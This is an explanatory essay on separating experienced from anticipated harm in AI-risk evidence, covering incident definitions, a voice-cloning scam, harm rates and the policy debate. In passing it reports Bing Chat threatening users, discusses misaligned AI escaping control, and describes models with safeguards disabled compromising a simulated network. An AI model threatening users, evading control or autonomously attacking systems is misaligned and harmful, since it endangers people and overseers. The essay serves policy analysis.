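# Separating experienced harm from anticipated harm in evidence about AI risk

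## What experienced and anticipated harm are, and what lies between them

Evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns two kinds of harm. Experienced harm has already happened to identifiable people, organisations or property, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match or the emptying of a bank account by a fraudster. Anticipated harm is harm that someone expects or fears but that has not happened. It includes harm that a member of the public worries about, an expert estimates or a regulator warns of, whether their grounds are good or bad.

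Both experienced and anticipated harm influence which AI risks get funded, researched and covered by law. The same database or official report often includes both, so readers can mistake a total for a count of experienced harms when much of it consists of warnings. The two are hard to separate because much of the evidence doesn't fit clearly into either category. An alleged harm is one that someone has reported, but nobody has established that it occurred or that AI contributed to it. A near miss is an event that would have hurt someone if chance or a safeguard had not prevented it. A hazard is a flaw in a system that could cause harm but has not yet done so. Forecasts are further removed from experienced harm, and general worry is further still.

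These categories can be ordered roughly by how much one has to assume before anybody is hurt. Documented harm requires no assumptions. Alleged harm requires the report to be true. A near miss requires slightly worse luck, and a hazard requires a whole chain of events, in which somebody finds the flaw, uses it and meets no obstacle. A forecast may depend on conditions that do not exist yet, and a worry need not specify any chain of events. Alleged harm fits this order poorly because it may be as real as documented harm, and the doubt is about what anyone knows, not about what took place. A near miss, however thoroughly documented, did not do the damage it threatened.

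### The OECD and CSET definitions

Much official work starts from definitions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in May 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Financial loss counts as harm to property and misuse counts as use, so a fraud committed with an AI system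 falls within the definition even if the system worked perfectly.

"Leads to" and "could plausibly lead to" call for different evidence. The first is a claim about the past, which an investigator can often check against bank records or system logs. The second is a claim about what is possible, and "plausibly" does not specify a probability. Two careful people may disagree about whether the same flaw is a hazard and find no record that would settle the matter. A year without the harm does not refute the claim either, since a plausible event may still not occur. Identifying incidents also takes judgement. The word "indirectly" allows long causal chains, so somebody has to decide whether the AI system contributed to the harm at the end of one, a decision called attribution.

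Read literally, the hazard definition also includes incidents, because anything that led to harm could plausibly have led to it. Perset and Aranda clearly do not intend this, since they contrast actual harm with potential harm throughout, but the reader has to supply the words "and has not".

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), developed from the experience of annotating about 100 AI incidents. Its glossary defines a harm event as a case in which "harm definitely occurred", and a harm issue as one in which harm did not occur but there was "a reasonable probability that it could have occurred". Near misses are issues with "an imminent potential for harm". The glossary definition of an issue refers to harm that could have happened, but the main text also includes harm that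 could reasonably happen in future, for example because self-driving systems have trouble seeing lanes through snow.

Their best example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, this is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue. The car has the same fault in all three cases, which differ only in whether a pedestrian is crossing and gets hurt.

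CSET's test of attribution is stricter than the OECD's. An indirect contribution is enough for an OECD incident, but Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to a harm that would not have occurred without it. For example, they exclude the driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. They also separate tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, which a third party can verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological harm or discrimination, about which reasonable people often disagree. When they adapted the framework to a real database, they stopped trying to distinguish intangible events from intangible issues because the reports seldom had enough detail.

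Because of the word "definitely", a case in which harm may or may not have occurred is neither an event nor an issue in CSET's sense. Such cases are common. In an early round of CSET annotation, 44 of the 100 AI Incident Database entries reviewed were classified as "unclear/unknown" on whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred.

That database, a public collection maintained by a non-profit group, has definitions that allow for doubt about whether harm has occurred. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". An issue can therefore include harm that has already happened but has not been detected. For example, the editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at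 Israeli checkpoints and were holding them back until there was a known misidentification of a Palestinian. If the system had already misidentified people and nobody had noticed, the database would class experienced harm as potential harm.

Tracking schemes classify near misses differently, so two honest trackers could report different numbers of incidents for the same week. The OECD calls near misses hazards, CSET calls them issues, and the AI Incident Database calls them incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts them as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the border between incident and near miss as unsettled, although some laws, including the EU's AI Act, tie their reporting duties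 mainly to harm that has occurred.

### One phone call at four points on the scale

In the autumn of 2026 a California mother lost $5,400 to callers who pretended to have kidnapped her daughter. According to NewsRadio WHAM 1180's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026), they had used AI to clone the daughter's voice. The financial loss is documented harm, since it is tangible and payments usually leave a trail. The AI's role needs separate evidence. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) says the mother heard "what sounded like" her daughter's terrified voice, and a terrified parent is in no position to tell a clone from an actress. Without a recording or the callers' equipment, the AI's role remains alleged. CSET's test also requires establishing whether she would have paid if a human accomplice had done the sobbing. That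 question matters much less under the OECD's definition, because it includes the word "indirectly".

Suppose another family gets the same call and ends it in time. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports an expert's advice that every family agree on a safe word. The parent asks for the word, the caller can't give it, and the parent hangs up without sending money. An event is a near miss only in relation to a particular harm, and here that harm is theft. The parent may still have spent several minutes believing that their child had been kidnapped. If the fright does lasting damage, the call would count as an incident, because the OECD includes psychological harm under health.

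A researcher who clones a colleague's voice, with permission, and fools a room of listeners has harmed nobody. The demonstration is good evidence of what the software can do, and so of a hazard. It doesn't show whether criminals will bother to use the software, whether frightened relatives will pay, or whether a bank will stop the transfer. Wei and Heim describe a useful intermediate step, the "situation", in which a hazard meets the outside world. Cloning software on a laboratory computer is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when a fraudster has the software and a clip of somebody's daughter speaking.

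The last case is a person who tells a pollster that such a call frightens them. Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents, so what the respondent fears may well be a hazard. The fear itself is not one, however many respondents share it, and no AI system has done anything in this case. The answer does document a real worry, which may have effects of its own, such as some people no longer answering the phone. A forecast of a 30% chance that losses to such calls will double next year is slightly closer to evidence, if only because other people can check it against next year's losses.

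### Where the evidence comes from

Incident trackers are public databases of AI incidents, which editors or software usually compile from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the largest automated tracker draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models then label events as incidents, hazards or neither. These labels may not always be accurate. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether harm had occurred in every report they took from the OECD's monitor before counting it.

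Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions, including many people who never went to a journalist or the police. They can ask about experienced or anticipated harm. People answering "Has this happened to you?" report an experience, relying on memory and on a guess about whether AI was involved, while people answering "How worried are you?" report a state of mind.

Complaint files hold what people report to an authority or a company, and most of it is alleged harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints about internet crime. It labels 22,364 of them "AI Related", which means only that the complaint refers to AI. In the FBI's wording, victims "claimed" losses of over $5 million to "distress" scams, which include the cloned-voice call.

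Forecasts are statements about how likely an outcome is, preferably with a probability and a date. They concern only anticipated harm, though forecasters commonly start from what has already happened. They are hard to judge until the date arrives, which for the most serious risks may be decades away or too late for the judgment to be useful.

Records of individual events miss some experienced harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a scale for rating the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, does not capture harm that builds up across many events, and gives the displacement of workers as an example. People who lose their livelihoods this way have experienced harm, but there may be no single incident for an editor to enter.

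### Exposure and harm rate

Even a perfect record of documented harm would not show how dangerous a system is. Suppose that an AI service has one million users in its first year and that 100 of them come to harm. In its second year it has three million users, and 150 come to harm. The count has risen by half. Exposure, which is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred, has meanwhile tripled. The harm rate is the amount of harm divided by exposure:

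- Year one: 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 harm per 10,000 users
- Year two: 150 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.5 harms per 10,000 users

So the rate has fallen by half. Both figures are correct. The count matters to anyone running a helpline for victims, because there are 50 more people to help. The rate shows whether the service has become safer for each user.

The answer also depends on what the number of cases is divided by. If the average user used the service ten times in the first year and twenty times in the second, uses rose from 10 million to 60 million, and the rate per use fell by three quarters. Most people at risk from voice-cloning fraud don't use the technology themselves, since anyone with a telephone and a relative can get a fraudulent call. The FBI calculates complaints per 100,000 residents for each state, which suits a crime that can reach anybody, but that figure depends on people's willingness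 to complain as well as the amount of crime, and it doesn't show how many fraudulent calls people received. A $50 loss and a $50,000 loss also each count as one case, so harm sometimes has to be measured in dollars or injuries instead.

Exposure also links the two kinds of harm. If the service grows to ten million users and the second year's rate holds, we should expect 500 harms. This anticipated figure is calculated from experienced harms, and the dispute is over whether the rate will hold. Exposure matters just as much when no harm has been recorded. By a standard statistical rule, no harm in 1,000 independent uses is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. A billion uses with no recorded harm would be reassuring, provided that somebody would have noticed any harm that occurred.

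Anyone using evidence about AI risk has to work out how to tell experienced from anticipated harm in a given record, how to correct the record for what it misses or exaggerates, and how much weight to give each kind of harm in a decision. There are three main views on how to weigh them. One is that documented harm should set priorities, because others can check the evidence for it. Another is that anticipated harm must count before anyone has documented it, because proof of some harms would come too late. The third is that public worry counts in its own right, whether or not it matches the danger.

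## The view that documented harm should set priorities

People hold this view for two different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on the estimate. Critics of the AI industry, among them the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, think that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI already harms. The two groups agree on this point but don't form a single school. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", and Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects that label from the critics' side.

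Put together, their strongest case runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators have limited money, staff and attention, so they must rank risks.
2. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can check, and a costlier restriction needs better reasons.
3. Documented harm supplies such reasons, because outsiders can examine what happened and to whom.
4. Nobody can supply a comparable reason for acting on AI catastrophe, because no method gives a trustworthy probability for it.
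5. Attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of people already harmed, and it suits the companies responsible.
6. Monitoring and general preparedness offer some protection against undocumented harms, and are worth their cost even if those harms never come.

Regulators should impose restrictions and focus most of their effort where harm has been documented. Anticipated harm justifies only measures that would still be worthwhile if the fear proved mistaken.

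Few people would deny that regulators have to set priorities, or that documented harm is good evidence. The claims about probability, attention and preparedness are much more disputable.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of catastrophe

A 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades would make that risk a top priority for any government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic only by appealing to past frequencies, a theory, or personal judgement.

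Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they pick, which is good enough for setting a price. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that is where most of the uncertainty lies. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for the AI we have now. If past harm can't show whether a catastrophe is likely, a regulator who ranks risks purely by documented harm has in effect assumed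 that one is unlikely.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as they get larger, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any that people have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, but both that assumption and the figure for the brain are shaky, and neither helps predict whether people would lose control of such an AI.

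That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", who specialise in forecasting itself, tried to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
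| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster on rare events, because a habit of overestimating such events is undetectable. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G rates a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times too high. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different sets of questions, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to show a better score under the logarithmic rule,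 and about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome.

That conclusion is too strong. Most of the noise in the calculation comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99 questions in 100, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tester who asked only about such events would need about 1,000 questions, a long but feasible test. It still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods carries over to forecasting extinction from AI, so the argument from track records depends on the missing reference class after all.

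Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This choice depends largely on that moral premise, and someone who thinks inaction also needs justifying will want to examine errors in both directions. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented on the essay that such deep uncertainty should make one doubt that claim too.

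They press the point so hard because the stakes are high. In a cost-benefit analysis, an official multiplies the badness of an outcome by its probability. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% chance would justify drastic measures, so a guess that is a hundred times too high could change a country's entire AI policy. They don't object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant record. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written in reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends a wider role for forecasts, partly because explicit probabilities let others see who has been right. That is a real advantage over vague warnings, although no one would survive an extinction to check the forecasts.

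### What "AI as Normal Technology" recommends instead

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent agents. If they are right, the most important risks come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. These risks would include entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations and mass surveillance.

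Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intent and does enormous damage, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this. They think misalignment resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to reduce it to zero or raise it to certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather fund research on misalignment than act on a current estimate of its probability.

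In the meantime, they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They reject "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They think such rules are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) consider an intervention more "extraordinary", and in need of a better justification, if it responds to anticipated rather than experienced harm, if it burdens people who did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. Their example is encryption. Fearing that criminals would use it, the US government imposed export controls on it and proposed compulsory back doors. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption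 became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. A legal review in Jotwell points out that their case against extraordinary measures does not count against laws on harms such as deepfakes.

Narayanan (2026) said in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards such self-improvement. They still favour resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

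### The argument from people already harmed

Bender and Gebru object to where effort goes, so their complaint would stand even if the probabilities were sound. Its best-known statement dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models, whose listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. In their reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The summary published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, as *Statement from the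 listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called it a privilege to ignore active harms.

Critics have continued to make this argument since the letter. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI policy that September. In October, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused technology leaders of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws.

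Bender made the latest statement of this view on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She told KIRO 7 (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026) that regulators should attend to "the real harms", including those to labour, education and healthcare, and listen to the people experiencing them. She fears that the industry's new money will help it steer officials towards hypothetical dangers.

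Listening to those people is good advice whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk. But even here, experienced and anticipated harm are easy to confuse. The same KIRO 7 report also quotes a computer science student who worries about whether he will find a job, which is anticipated harm.

A list of present harms, however long, can't establish that concern about catastrophe causes people to put less effort into addressing them. Survey experiments can test whether stories about catastrophe reduce people's concern for present victims, but finding out whether officials neglect those victims would require looking at budgets and legislative calendars. Some measures also serve both causes. For example, a rule that makes companies disclose failures helps people worried about either kind of harm. Even if companies profit from warning about catastrophe, as critics charge, the warnings may be true.

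### Producing evidence as well as using it

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argues that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It recommends that governments monitor harm after release, protect outside researchers who probe systems in good faith, encourage companies to test models before release and require them to disclose more about their safety practices. Testing before release produces evidence about harm that has not happened, so the proposal does not rely only on documented harm.

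*AI as Normal Technology* makes the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and note that journalists' choice of stories biases the AI Incident Database. They would judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it generates. For example, releasing a model openly makes it easier for outsiders to study risks, while keeping it closed makes it easier to monitor how people use it.

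### Harms that leave no record

Some serious harms leave no record, or leave one too late to be of use. Slow harms involve no single event to record and are hard to attribute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, and some uses of AI will resemble social media. Other harms stay private. An applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved, and a company may keep its own failures quiet. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even Europe's reporting rules could miss serious incidents. One example it gives of the danger is a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal that came to light only later. Unprecedented harms, by definition, have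 no record. Critics add that a high bar for evidence can discourage people from looking for it.

People who hold this view propose monitoring and resilience to deal with harms that have not been documented. Requiring reports of adverse events and legally protecting whistleblowers and researchers would reveal many private harms. Slow harms are harder to document because monitors also need to know what would have happened without AI. Monitoring offers little protection against a sudden catastrophe unless smaller failures come first.

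Resilience has to cover that case. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would suffer less from a cyberattack, whether a criminal or a misaligned AI launched it, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would hinder anyone trying to make a pathogen. Nobody needs to estimate the probability of extinction to adopt these measures, but somebody has to decide which hospitals and which pathogens come first, and that is a judgement about anticipated harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience, so for now people mostly don't have this protection.

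Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the resilience measures they favour, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. That plan works only if the warning comes early enough for them to act. Astronomers tracking the asteroid YR4 could expect better measurements years before its possible impact in 2032, but nobody has a comparable timetable for AI.

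## The view that anticipated harm must count before it is documented

People who favour acting earlier doubt that a regulator who waits for documented harm would get a warning in time. No single work sets out their whole case, which goes roughly like this:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so regulators can't let them happen, learn from them and put them right.
2. AI systems change faster than records accumulate, so the record mostly describes older and weaker systems.
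3. Some harms are much easier to observe than others. A regulator who demands a high standard of proof will neglect those that are hard to observe, however serious they are.
4. Tests, simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies can give good reason to expect a harm that nobody has yet suffered.
5. AI companies hold much of the missing evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves, so waiting may not bring it out.

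If all this is right, regulators should act on a well-supported expectation of harm, beginning with rules that make companies produce evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how quickly AI is improving at hacking by estimating the length of the cybersecurity tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the faster pace, if investigators take a year to establish what an AI system did, the newest systems can by then handle tasks about six times as long. AISI calls such measures inexact because AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

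*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can foresee harm without observing it. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. The example makes prediction look easier than it usually is. Physicists had a good theory of nuclear fission, and they still exploded a test device before anyone used the bomb. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, so they have to rely more on tests.

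### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts help to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI's capabilities leap suddenly. Bommasani and colleagues quote this version of the dilemma from the report's first edition, published in January 2025.

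The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the risks of acting early more severely than the first. It warns that policymakers who move too soon may entrench ineffective measures or adopt harmful ones, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. Because early rules can also be hard to reverse, anyone who appeals to irreversibility has to compare how hard each mistake would be to undo. The American restrictions on encryption were a mistake that courts and later administrations could undo, but nobody could undo the release of an engineered pathogen once it had spread.

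Bengio and colleagues also sort risks by the kind of evidence behind them. Criminals demonstrably use AI for scams and fake intimate images, although data on how often this happens are limited. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Biological weapons fall in between. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

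The report recommends no policies. Its writing group includes both Kapoor and Stephen Casper, whose views on how to escape the dilemma differ considerably.

### Biased evidence and the tobacco precedent

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators should stop treating a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" regulation, including one from Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. They accept the use of evidence, but say that too high a standard makes regulators neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased.

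Some of the bias comes from companies' choices about what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Bias also arises because some effects are hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler prejudices remain in what the model associates with different people.

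Unprecedented harms are the extreme case. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes led people to neglect safety warnings. Nine safe flights are compatible with a risk as high as about 28% per flight, so they gave little reason for reassurance. However, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, so the disaster had some precedent, and a regulator who took near misses seriously would have had some evidence of the danger.

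Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger, then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, who had helped run the tobacco campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later turned against it and called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

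To illustrate the parallel, the paper prints three unlabelled quotations for readers to identify. One is from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. The quotations do sound alike, but sincere people also ask for more evidence and are sometimes right to do so.

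Tobacco is a poor precedent for acting on anticipated harm. By 1965 smoking had been killing people for decades, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that it caused lung cancer in men. The industry was disputing what had caused deaths that had already happened. Fossil fuels and the ozone layer are better precedents. Oreskes and Conway describe scientists whose predictions of damage led others to look for it before anyone had detected it. A regulator who refused to fund research until there was damage to study would have learned of the damage later.

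The warnings proved right in all these precedents. To learn how often early action is worthwhile, one would also need to count the false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues, who also use the tobacco and oil industries as case studies, caution that AI companies may not share those industries' motives.

### Rules whose first purpose is evidence

The policies Casper and colleagues recommend are milder than the comparison with tobacco might suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think that the less regulators know,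 the more they need process rules that produce information. They argue that if governments want evidence-based policy, "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence".

They list 15 such goals, designed to be useful whichever risks turn out to be real. For example:

- Developers register their most advanced models with the government, including models they don't release.
- Independent assessors examine those models and report their methods and findings.
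- Developers monitor how people use a model after release and report on its effects.
- Developers document whether and how they could shut a system down.
- Courts may compare a defendant's safety documents with those of similar companies.

The last of these deals with a perverse incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because an email from a worried engineer can help the other side win a lawsuit. A company that investigates a hazard may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. If the law required documentation and courts could compare it, a thin file would count against the company. The February 2025 assessment found that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the UK only one, by having a government institute. No jurisdiction it covered allowed the comparison in court.

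Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that the rules would burden developers by saying that major companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. Others fear that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues say it might, but only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

*Pitfalls* is too quick to call the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible". Such a rule usually applies above a threshold of money or computing power, and whoever sets that threshold assumes that the danger lies mainly in the largest models. If that assumption is wrong, regulators will collect paperwork from the wrong companies. Still, much of the paper's list resembles the disclosure and monitoring that Narayanan and his co-authors proposed in *Science*. The remaining disagreement is about substantive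 restrictions on systems that have not yet hurt anyone, and *Pitfalls* offers no test for when those restrictions are justified.

### What separates a supported expectation from a bare fear

Such a test should at least exclude fears that nobody can check. An expectation deserves more weight when its proponents can explain how the harm would happen, someone has measured the capability the harm requires, and the proponents have named in advance a threshold that a system could fail to reach. "AI will end in disaster" meets none of these conditions. Meeting all three doesn't establish how probable the harm is, and the expectation may still be wrong, but critics have something to examine.

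Cyberattacks are a good example. In such an attack, someone gives an AI model a target, and the model finds a way in without needing a skilled human. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the threshold at which it would class a model's hacking ability as "Critical". Put simply, the model must be able to exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Models can fall short on tests like these. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any rated "Elite".

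AISI published a more striking measurement on 1 December 2026. With help from a security company, it had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger defences than the institute's earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the part that held the research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

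| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

In April, by contrast, the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation, of a weakly defended network, did so in only 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's chief executive said they had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

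Nobody lost any data or money, because the company didn't exist. The conditions also made the task easier than a real attack on a similar network would be. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public uses them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent security updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was also small and had no real users or cloud services. However, the models might have done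 better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%. The main uncertainties are how far the result carries over to other networks and whether attackers can obtain such a model without its safeguards. The institute also did not measure how much the models would add to what a human attacker can already do. Bommasani and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk and think policymakers should focus on it.

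The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* the same day, without waiting for victims. It warned that advances in AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. Strengthening networks is a fairly easy response to justify, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this kind of resilience. The test result alone would be a weaker argument for banning a model, because it was obtained without the safeguards a released model would have.

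### Whether anything could refute a feared harm

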